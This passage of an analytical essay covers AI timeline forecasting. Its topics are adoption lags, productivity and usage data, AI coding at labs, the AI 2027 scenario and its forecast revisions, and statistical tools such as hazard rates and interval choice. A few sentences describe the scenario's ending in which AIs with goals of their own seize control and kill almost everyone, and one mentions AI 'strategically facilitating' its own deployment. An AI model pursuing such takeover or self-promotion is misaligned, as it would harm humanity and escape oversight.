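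Critics of this view say that the usual lags apply to technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption. For example, people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. But a capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's systems, train the staff, and draft the application to the regulator. Sarma and colleagues also note that sufficiently capable systems might shorten the stages by "strategically facilitating their own deployment".

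The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025). Patel argues that if AI could work like a person, companies would find it easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. Companies already hire millions of people every year despite the cost and risk of a bad hire. On this view, slow adoption mostly shows that AI isn't good enough yet, and the gap between ability and deployment would close once it was.

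Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the apparent speed of AI adoption comes from counting people who have tried it. Reuters reported in February 2023 that, by one estimate, ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. But people can have access to an ability without using it. In their guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures Altman gave in August 2025. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a given day.

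That example also shows how a company can remove a bottleneck by changing its product. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it began choosing the type of model for users automatically, and within days the share of free users who used reasoning rose to 7%. The change got around much of the limit that users' slow-changing habits had seemed to impose.

Narayanan, Kapoor and several contributors to the *AI 2027* scenario agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) that AI short of "strong AGI" would behave like a normal technology, but that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not. They still disagree, mainly about how soon such a system might arrive and how many of the limits would apply to it. Better AI can plainly reduce the cost of writing software and learning how a company works, but it is less clear that it can shorten a clinical trial that has to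 wait for patients to recover or die, or make a court reach a verdict sooner.

### Maturity models

Stage models also exist for individual companies. The Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts companies into four stages of AI maturity. In its 2022 survey of 721 companies, 28% were experimenting, 34% were building pilot projects, 31% were developing AI ways of working, and 7% were "AI future-ready". Companies in the first two stages had below-average financial results for their industries, while those in the last two had above-average results.

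This is a reasonable classification, but a single survey can't show that companies move through the stages in order, or that moving up improves their results. Rich, well-run companies may just be more able to pay for AI. Similar claims for Nolan's stages of computing growth failed. A company can also skip the early stages. A pilot project tests whether AI can fit into an existing way of working, and a company founded in 2026 with AI agents doing most of its programming has no older way of working for AI to fit into.

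### How far use has spread

Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI depend on what a survey asks and which firms it covers. In the autumn of 2025, the US Census Bureau found that about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. When it broadened the question to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 17%. McKinsey's survey that year, which leans toward large organizations, put regular use in at least one function at 88%. An analyst who defines deployment as half of firms using AI could therefore conclude that it has already happened or that it is years away, depending on the survey.

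The share of working hours in which people use AI measures the depth of adoption better than the share of people who use it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American workers repeatedly for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By August 2025, more than half of working-age adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 5.7% of working hours, up from 4.1% in November 2024. Todd notes that most forecasters on the expert panel had expected about 4% by the end of 2025. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected 18% by 2030. More recently, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

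Revenue has grown faster still. According to Todd, superforecasters (generalists with the best records at predicting world events) expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

National productivity data show little economic effect from AI. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

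A rough calculation suggests why the economic effect would be hard to detect so far. Suppose AI makes people 25% more productive in the hours when they use it. If they use it in 5.7% of hours, total output per hour rises by about 1.4%. Spread over the nearly three years between ChatGPT's launch and the August 2025 survey, that is around half a percentage point a year, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. If use then rises to 18% of hours over five years, the extra gain is about 0.6 points a year. That would matter a lot over a decade, but economists might need several years of data to be sure of it.

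The calculation assumes that AI assists people while they work. An agent that works unattended overnight adds output without adding any AI-assisted hours, so surveys of working time will miss more and more of AI's contribution if agents take over whole tasks. The effect would then appear in productivity data before it appeared in usage data, making the stages seem to occur in the wrong order.

Whether economic effects come last depends on which effect is meant, because investment in AI can raise GDP before the use of AI raises productivity. Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, with most of the money going to imports. Investors are paying for computers because they expect future use, so the spending comes before the productivity gains that are supposed to justify it. In Victorian Britain, spending on railways also came before the expected productivity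 gains.

### More code, fewer releases

Programming is the best place to look for short gaps between AI ability and economic effect. Programmers adopt new tools quickly, software needs no factory, and a mistake in an app is usually easy to fix.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI does not move from ability to deployment to economic effect in a predictable order. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they estimated that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise by even that much. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it before a release, and users have to want the software before they download it.

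Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of bottleneck, known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

An increase of 180% makes s equal to 2.8, and a 30% rise in releases is an overall speed-up of 1.3. The formula fits these figures if coding was about 36% of the work of releasing software. With that share, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. The figures are rough, because 180% is the top of the estimated range and more code isn't quite the same as faster coding. But they show how a large, real gain in ability can have a modest effect even when users aren't reluctant.

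The gap closes only as AI takes on tasks other than coding. Nearly all the remaining delay lies in those tasks, so the gap's length is hard to predict from how quickly AI improves at coding.

### Use inside the laboratories

AI companies are the first to use their own tools, and they are further along in adopting AI than anyone else. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly.

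Research has sped up much less than coding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

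By the same formula, if coding became 45 times faster and the work as a whole became 1.7 times faster, coding would be about 42% of the work. Making Claude write code even faster would then add almost nothing to the overall speed-up. Some of the remaining work is slow for reasons that have little to do with writing code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

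AI has also begun to take over some of that work. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but errors in the ratings probably don't explain all of such a large rise in six months.

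Internal use makes it harder to say where deployment begins. RAND's second stage requires widely used products, so a model that only its makers use hasn't reached it. Yet such a model can already do economically important work, including speeding up the development of its successors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in companies and universities, held in the late summer of 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

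If those seventeen are right, the date a model goes on sale will become a less and less reliable guide to when the ability first existed. Outsiders could be using medicines or software that a system helped create before they could use the system or even knew it existed.

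## What goes wrong when a forecast is given as a single year?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story about a company that uses its own AI to build better AI, has a year in its title. In it, an American company comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. About a year later it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task. In one of the two endings, AIs with goals of their own take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and manages to make its AI safe.

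The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025. US vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview that May, according to *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a January 2026 Guardian story. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Many other readers argued mainly about the year.

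### Why the authors chose 2027

When the group began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. It was still 2027 in January 2025 but had moved to 2028 by February. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the authors, gave two reasons for not changing the story's dates: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, another author, confirms this in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

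By then, nobody's overall median was 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario, gave dates for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
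| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, a year later than his median for the superhuman coder. *Comments on AI 2027*, a forum post, called the title *AI 2027* "very odd" given these dates and complained that the authors' "warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". A member of the group replied that all the authors had a mode of roughly 2027 and gave the superhuman coder at least a 20% chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%, with a median of early 2028. The member also conceded that the group could lose credibility if 2027 passed without such a coder, and perhaps should have moved the story later.

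Alexander told readers to think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning faster than about four fifths of the possibilities. Few readers would guess this from the title. The most likely single year can still be 2027, because the forecast has a long tail of later years.

### How a mode became a delay

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. The Guardian said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", with autonomous coding now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported "about a three-year delay".

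Lifland objected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the old figure was a mode, while the new one came from running the model once with every parameter at its median value. Such a run gives a single trajectory, which doesn't always match the median of many simulations. The papers also attributed the new figure to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's parameters, which the model's website used by default.

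Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller delay for Kokotajlo and a larger one for Lifland:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 (from December 2024) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a bare year means the middle of that year, as Lifland assumes, Kokotajlo's median slipped by about two and a half years after the scenario came out. Measured from the year in the title, the slip looks like three and a half years, but his median was already a year later than the title at publication. The most likely year moved less. Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both men.

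The journalists had a real delay to report. The Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines were longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. The group admits it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had added a note about the mode to the scenario's front page on 22 November 2025, seven months after publication.

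Both men had earlier changed their forecasts by decades. Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting site in 2018 imply a median of roughly 2070, and by November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. These figures don't all refer to the same event, so part of the change may come from differences in the question, but a slip of two or three years is still small by comparison.

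Subtracting one median date from another also gives a misleading estimate of the time between them. In the interview, Lifland gave 2032 as his median for full coding automation and 2035 for AGI. His median for the gap was only about 1.25 years, rather than the three years that subtraction gives, because the median of a sum of long-tailed waits generally isn't the sum of their medians.

### Three milestones in 2026

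The group's forecasts for 2026 use three milestones, which are easy to mix up. Automated Coder (AC) is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is reached when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

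| Date of forecast | AC | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | Both about 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | – | All authors: likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

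Dates without a percentage are medians. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, made the April change mainly because AI's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

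The big change came in November, after METR estimated how much progress had sped up at Anthropic. January's "December 2030" was a date for TED-AI, while November's "2027" was for SAR. A headline comparing the two could wrongly report that the forecast had moved more than three years earlier. For TED-AI, the November forecast gives a range of probabilities that includes 50% by the end of 2027, so the median could fall on either side of New Year 2028.

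The forecasts are also conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that from August the authors assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing it down, so some of the change since April may come from answering a different question. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to pause, or at least substantially slow, their most advanced work. If the companies agree, SAR may not arrive in 2027, but that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong.

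Their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out both the condition and the probabilities. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives only the earliest date in a range. The headline is also about superintelligence, which is considerably more advanced than SAR.

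### The case for broad distributions

Toby Ord, in the Forethought essay that compared AGI to a cloud, thinks the problem starts before forecasts reach the headlines. In his view, people argue about whether timelines are short or long, when most of them should have broad timelines.

One of Ord's reasons is that experts disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. To hold a narrow range, you have to think that well-informed people who disagree with you are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. Many of them also work in different fields and have evidence that no one person is well placed to judge.

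The other reason is that experts' own forecasts are broad. Ord looked at Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Even the most likely presidential term for its arrival had only a 35% chance. So one of the best-known advocates of short timelines thought there was a one in ten chance of waiting about 25 years or more. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo had said "four years", almost everyone would have heard "between 3 and 5 years".

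Other forecasts have the same shape. When Epoch AI summarized the leading estimates in 2023, every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Ord's own forecast for "transformative AI" has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

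I think the second reason is stronger than the first.

Amodei and Erdil gave dates for different events, so they disagree by less than their dates suggest. Disagreement between forecasters also justifies a broad forecast only while nobody can tell who is better informed, and new evidence can show who is.

Forecasters who share evidence can still differ in how uncertain they are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the same model and mostly the same data in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. A reader given only their medians, which were just over two years apart, would have missed the forty-year gap between the late ends of their intervals.

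A broad forecast can still miss the outcome. Ord's 97-year interval starts in about 2029, so Ord gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving before then. If TED-AI arrives in 2027 and quickly speeds up science, the outcome will fall outside that interval.

### What a dated story is good for

Lifland defends the scenario by arguing that vague claims are more likely to be true but less useful. By writing out the details, the authors noticed things they might otherwise have missed. For example, they spent some time on an ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but they couldn't make it realistic because they found it so hard to invent plausible international politics that would allow the delay.

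Any particular detail in the story is unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the story's AIs end up with. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this, because the story would then be too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is about a 60% chance that it happens at least once in thirty months.

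Dates also let people check a story. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten lists some of its errors. The story put US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that hadn't appeared by April 2025. Alexander still thought the story did remarkably well for something written before ChatGPT.

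*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, the group's estimate was 70–90%. Some predictions had failed. China had not merged its AI projects, as far as Lifland and Kokotajlo knew, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had barely moved.

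Readers' corrections also helped. By 7 May 2025, five weeks after publication, they had led Lifland to revise both models behind the scenario, making the median forecast for a superhuman coder two years later in each. But Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the story, and thinks the scenario's name was one reason so many people focused on the date.

The year in the title probably helped to attract attention, which was part of the purpose. The other benefits come from the dates inside the story, so they would have remained under a different title. The authors included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident, but they didn't take the same precaution with the year.

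### Does the November update vindicate 2027?

It doesn't show that the year was right, because one forecast can't confirm another. Someone who judged the title by the authors' current views would have called it wrong in January 2026 and right in November, although none of the three milestones had arrived in between. Also, superintelligence arrives by about the end of 2027 in the story, while the authors now give roughly even odds to TED-AI, which is less advanced.

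Other people have also moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also covers the many skeptics. Much of this movement followed the same METR report, so the revised forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

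On one measure, checking the world against a dated story worked better than relying on Kokotajlo's model. In August, progress at 75% of the story's pace implied AC in mid-2027. The model gave a date around the end of that year, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier to account for the story. METR's estimate then implied that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the story's schedule, an outcome with less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast. That estimate from METR is uncertain.

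Forecasts that were too early have also been less wrong recently than those that were too late. Todd scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, except the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. This is some reason to take early dates seriously, though it doesn't support 2027 in particular.

What happens by the end of 2027 will be better evidence. In April 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman coder by then at nearly 50%, while the FutureSearch forecasters put it at roughly 10%. If one arrives by then, the evidence will favor Kokotajlo's forecast over theirs by nearly five to one. If none does, it will favor theirs by less than two to one, even if many people say that *AI 2027* got it wrong.

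## How is a median placed inside a high-risk window?

A forecaster derives both the median and the high-risk window from the same arrival distribution, rather than choosing a window and then putting a median in it. The window covers the years when arrival is unusually likely if it hasn't happened already. The median often falls inside the window, but it doesn't have to.

For example, suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 thinks that current methods will either reach some milestone in 2028 or 2029, or stall. They give the milestone no chance in 2027, a 30% chance in 2028 or 2029, and a 4% chance in each later year if it hasn't been reached by then. The hazard rate is about 16% a year in 2028 and 2029, four times the later rate, so the high-risk window is obvious. But the median is early 2038, eight years after the window closes.

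### The procedure

1. Define the milestone and state any conditions on the forecast.
2. Decide how likely it is that the milestone never arrives.
3. Draw the cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date.
4. Read off the dates at which the curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
5. Calculate the hazard rate for each year.
6. Mark the years in which the hazard rate is well above that of the years before and after.

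A good definition lets people who disagree about AI agree on whether the milestone has arrived. Lifland and Jurkovic used numbers to try to do this. By their definition, a company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. They date the milestone to when the company has such a system internally. They thought its internal systems could be anywhere from a week to six months ahead of its public ones.

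Their forecast also assumes no pandemic, nuclear war or other large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no deliberate slowdown. These conditions rule out many of the ways a milestone could fail to arrive, so they should lower the chance of "never". Readers who overlook them will think the forecast is more confident than it is.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel separates "never" from the date. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the panel asked for the probability that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it does. For most plans, "not before 2100" is close enough to "never".

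If a forecast includes a chance that the event never happens, the cumulative curve levels off below 100%, which mostly affects the late end of the forecast. In the invented lognormal forecast, the median wait is 4 years and the 90% date is 14.4 years away. If the forecaster adds a 5% chance of never and keeps the same curve for the other 95%, the median moves about three months later, but the 90% date moves to 20.2 years away. If the chance of never is above 10%, there is no 90% date, and the forecaster should say so.

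For the hazard rate, let S be the chance that the milestone has not yet arrived. Over a span of *n* years,

yearly hazard = 1 − (S at the end / S at the start)^(1/n).

This gives the constant yearly risk that would take S from its starting value to its ending value.

The last step needs some judgment, because there is no standard rule for how far a year's risk must exceed that of its neighbors. It is best to choose a threshold before doing the calculation. Some curves have no window under any sensible threshold. In the lognormal example without "never", the hazard is 8% in the first year, 18% in the second, 19% in the third and still 16% in the seventh. Because the risk rises quickly and then hardly falls, the dangerous period has a clear start but no clear end.

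A forecaster who marks an end to the window should have a reason to expect the risk to fall after it. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, assumed that the growth of computing power for AI would halve from 2029 if nobody had built a superhuman coder by then, because companies would struggle to keep increasing their spending. They also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028. On those assumptions, progress is fastest before the slowdown and decreases each year after it.

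### Why "never" breaks the mean

The mean wait is the sum of each possible wait multiplied by its probability. "Never" has no number of years to multiply by its probability. If a forecaster gives it a 1% chance and substitutes a very long wait, 100 years adds one year to the mean, 1,000 years adds ten, and 10,000 years adds a hundred. The forecast gives no basis for choosing among these numbers, so the mean depends on an arbitrary choice.

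The median doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on "never" coming after the halfway date, not on how long after. It exists unless the chance of "never" is above 50%.

The chance that AGI never arrives is rarely small enough to ignore. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* mentions two ordinary reasons it might never arrive: a catastrophe that AGI didn't cause and an indefinite ban on developing it. The post suggests stating the chance of "never" alongside the timeline number whenever that chance isn't negligible.

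### Two kinds of 80% interval

The usual 80% interval, from the 10% date to the 90% date, is called equal-tailed. Many other intervals also hold 80% of the probability, and one of them is the shortest.

For the lognormal wait, starting from January 2027, the two look quite different:

| 80% interval | Dates | Length | Chance of arriving earlier | Chance of arriving later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | February 2028 to May 2041 | 13.3 years | 10% | 10% |
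| Shortest | March 2027 to May 2036 | 9.1 years | 0.2% | 19.8% |

The shortest interval covers the years where the curve is highest and leaves out the long tail. It sounds more precise, but when it misses, the event will almost always come after the interval ends. A reader who assumes that the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates will think a date after May 2036 is half as likely as it is.

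The equal-tailed interval also has a technical advantage. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that it is "elicitable", meaning that some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report the interval they really believe. The shortest interval isn't elicitable for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, so a forecaster paid by results could have a reason to report something other than their true shortest interval.

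Brehmer and Gneiting found that the modal interval is also elicitable. The forecaster fixes the interval's length and looks for the position that contains the most probability, such as the most likely four-year period. This is useful for someone whose plans have a fixed length, but it isn't a high-risk window, because it depends on the probability as seen from today rather than the hazard rate.

### A forecast by presidential term

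In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by US presidential term, to give spans that people can plan around: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The other columns below are calculated from these four numbers, with the current term counted as the three years left in January 2026.

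| Term | Chance seen from January 2026 | Chance if it hasn't arrived before the term | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | – | – |

In the second row, there is a 72% chance that the milestone hasn't arrived when the term starts and a 37% chance that it still hasn't when the term ends. The annual hazard is therefore 1 − (37/72)^(1/4), or about 15%. That is one and a half times the rate on either side, so the high-risk window runs from January 2029 to January 2033, which includes the median of 2030.

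The hazard rate for a given year is the risk people would face if they reached that year without the milestone. Dividing each term's probability by its length instead gives the average probability per year as estimated from January 2026, which is 9.3 percentage points for the current term and 8.75 for the next. By that measure, the next term looks slightly safer.

The dates of this window come from the US Constitution rather than from AI, and Kokotajlo's other figures suggest that the risk rises earlier. The AI Futures Project gives his median more exactly as December 2030. His cumulative probability therefore rises from 28% to 50% in just under two years after January 2029, or over 11 points a year. He also thought 2028 was the most likely single year, so its probability must be at least that high. This makes the hazard about 14% or more in 2028, compared with 8% or less in 2026 and 2027.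 With these extra figures, the window opens in January 2028, and the hazard is highest in 2029 and 2030, at between 17% and 18%. The four years from January 2028 have a combined probability of roughly 40%, compared with 35% for the most likely presidential term, which starts a year later.

These numbers are one person's estimates at one time. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April his dates were already earlier. Each new forecast needs its own window, even when the method stays the same.

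### When nothing happens

If the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2029 and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else, he would remove the 28% he gave to the first term and scale up the rest to total 100%. The next term's chance would become 35/72, or 49%. The term after it would have 18%, leaving 33% for later years.

The median then falls in the spring of 2033, just after the end of the next term. A newspaper would probably report this shift of more than two years as a delay, although the forecaster hasn't changed his mind about anything.

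The same news raises the chance of arrival during the next term from 35% to 49% but lowers the chance of arrival by the end of that term from 63% to 49%. Someone could quote the first change to argue that the forecaster has become more worried, or the second to argue that the forecaster has become less worried.

The interval doesn't have to shrink as time passes. In January 2026, the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If three years pass without the event, the early end moves to the summer of 2029. The late end also moves later, because the last tenth of the remaining 72% of the probability starts later than the last tenth of the original distribution. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could rise if timelines came to look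 longer, because the probability would then be "smeared out over more years".

Removing the past years and rescaling the rest only works if the original curve already accounts for what a year without the milestone implies about later years. If each year of work brings the milestone closer, a year without it makes it more likely in the next. But if nobody knows how hard the problem is, a year without the milestone is also a sign that the problem is harder than people thought, which makes the milestone less likely in the next year.

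A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, formalizes the second possibility. Its rules start with a chance of success in the first "trial", such as a year of research, and lower it after every failure. The simplest kind can be written as

chance in the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n),

where p is the first-trial chance and n is the number of failures so far. With p at 10%, three empty years lower the yearly chance to 1/13, or 7.7%. A separate input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures change the estimate, and the forecaster must also decide what counts as a trial and when the trials began.

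Kokotajlo's curve combines both effects, since the hazard climbs until about 2030 and then falls. But by January 2029 he would know more than that the milestone hadn't arrived. He would also have three years of evidence about AI's abilities, which could easily outweigh the calculation, so the calculation is mainly useful as a baseline. If his median in January 2029 is 2033, his view has barely changed, but if it is still 2030, he has become considerably more confident that the milestone is near.

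### Adding up the stages

When a milestone is the last of several stages, the forecaster needs a distribution for the length of each gap between stages and some idea of how the gaps are related. Suppose each of three gaps has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting five. The median for each gap is one year, so the medians add up to three years.

The total is three years only if all three gaps are short. If the gaps are independent, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. The most likely total is seven years, from one long gap and two short ones, and this is also the median.

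The answer changes if the gaps tend to be long or short together. The middle column below assumes that they are perfectly correlated 30% of the time and independent otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.3 between any two.

| Total wait | Independent gaps | Correlation of 0.3 | Fully correlated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 33% | 60% |
| 7 years | 43% | 30% | 0% |
| 11 years | 29% | 20% | 0% |
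| 15 years | 6% | 16% | 40% |

With fully correlated gaps, the median is three years, but there is a 40% chance of waiting fifteen years. The mean is 7.8 years in all three cases. A forecaster who estimates every gap correctly can still be wrong about the median by four years if they misjudge whether the same causes delay all the gaps.

Cost estimators often face this problem. In *Correlation between Cost Elements*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, simulated the cost of building an airframe. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related parts raised the median only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. Correlation doesn't change the mean of a total, and in GAO's ranges the median of each part is close to its mean, so the median of the total hardly moved. In the three-gap example, by contrast,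 each gap has a median of one year but a mean of 2.6. GAO notes that estimators often have no data on correlation, and cites a handbook from the US defense department and NASA that recommends 0.3 as a default. GAO's rule of thumb is that even a rough guess is better than leaving correlation out.

Lifland and Jurkovic used this approach for AI. One of their models starts when AI does about as well as the best humans on a set of AI research tasks, and lists seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. The gaps include handling very large codebases, working without automatic feedback, and becoming fast and cheap enough. Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so no gap can be negative. Lifland's medians for the gaps range from 1.4 to 18 months and add up to about 42 months. Medians from the company FutureSearch add up to about 75 months.

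These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the model then shortens to allow for AI speeding up research. The model also sets the correlation between the gaps at 0.7, because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. The last of the seven gaps covers unforeseen difficulties, and Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months. Forecasters who leave out this allowance assume that their list of stages is complete.

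Brendan Halstead made a similar allowance by hand in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The group's model forecasts the gap between Automated Coder and TED-AI. Halstead thought the model might omit some sequential steps, so he gave the gap a one in four chance of a six-month minimum. Because the model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up computer hardware design, he capped the gap in most simulations at two, five or ten years, each equally likely.

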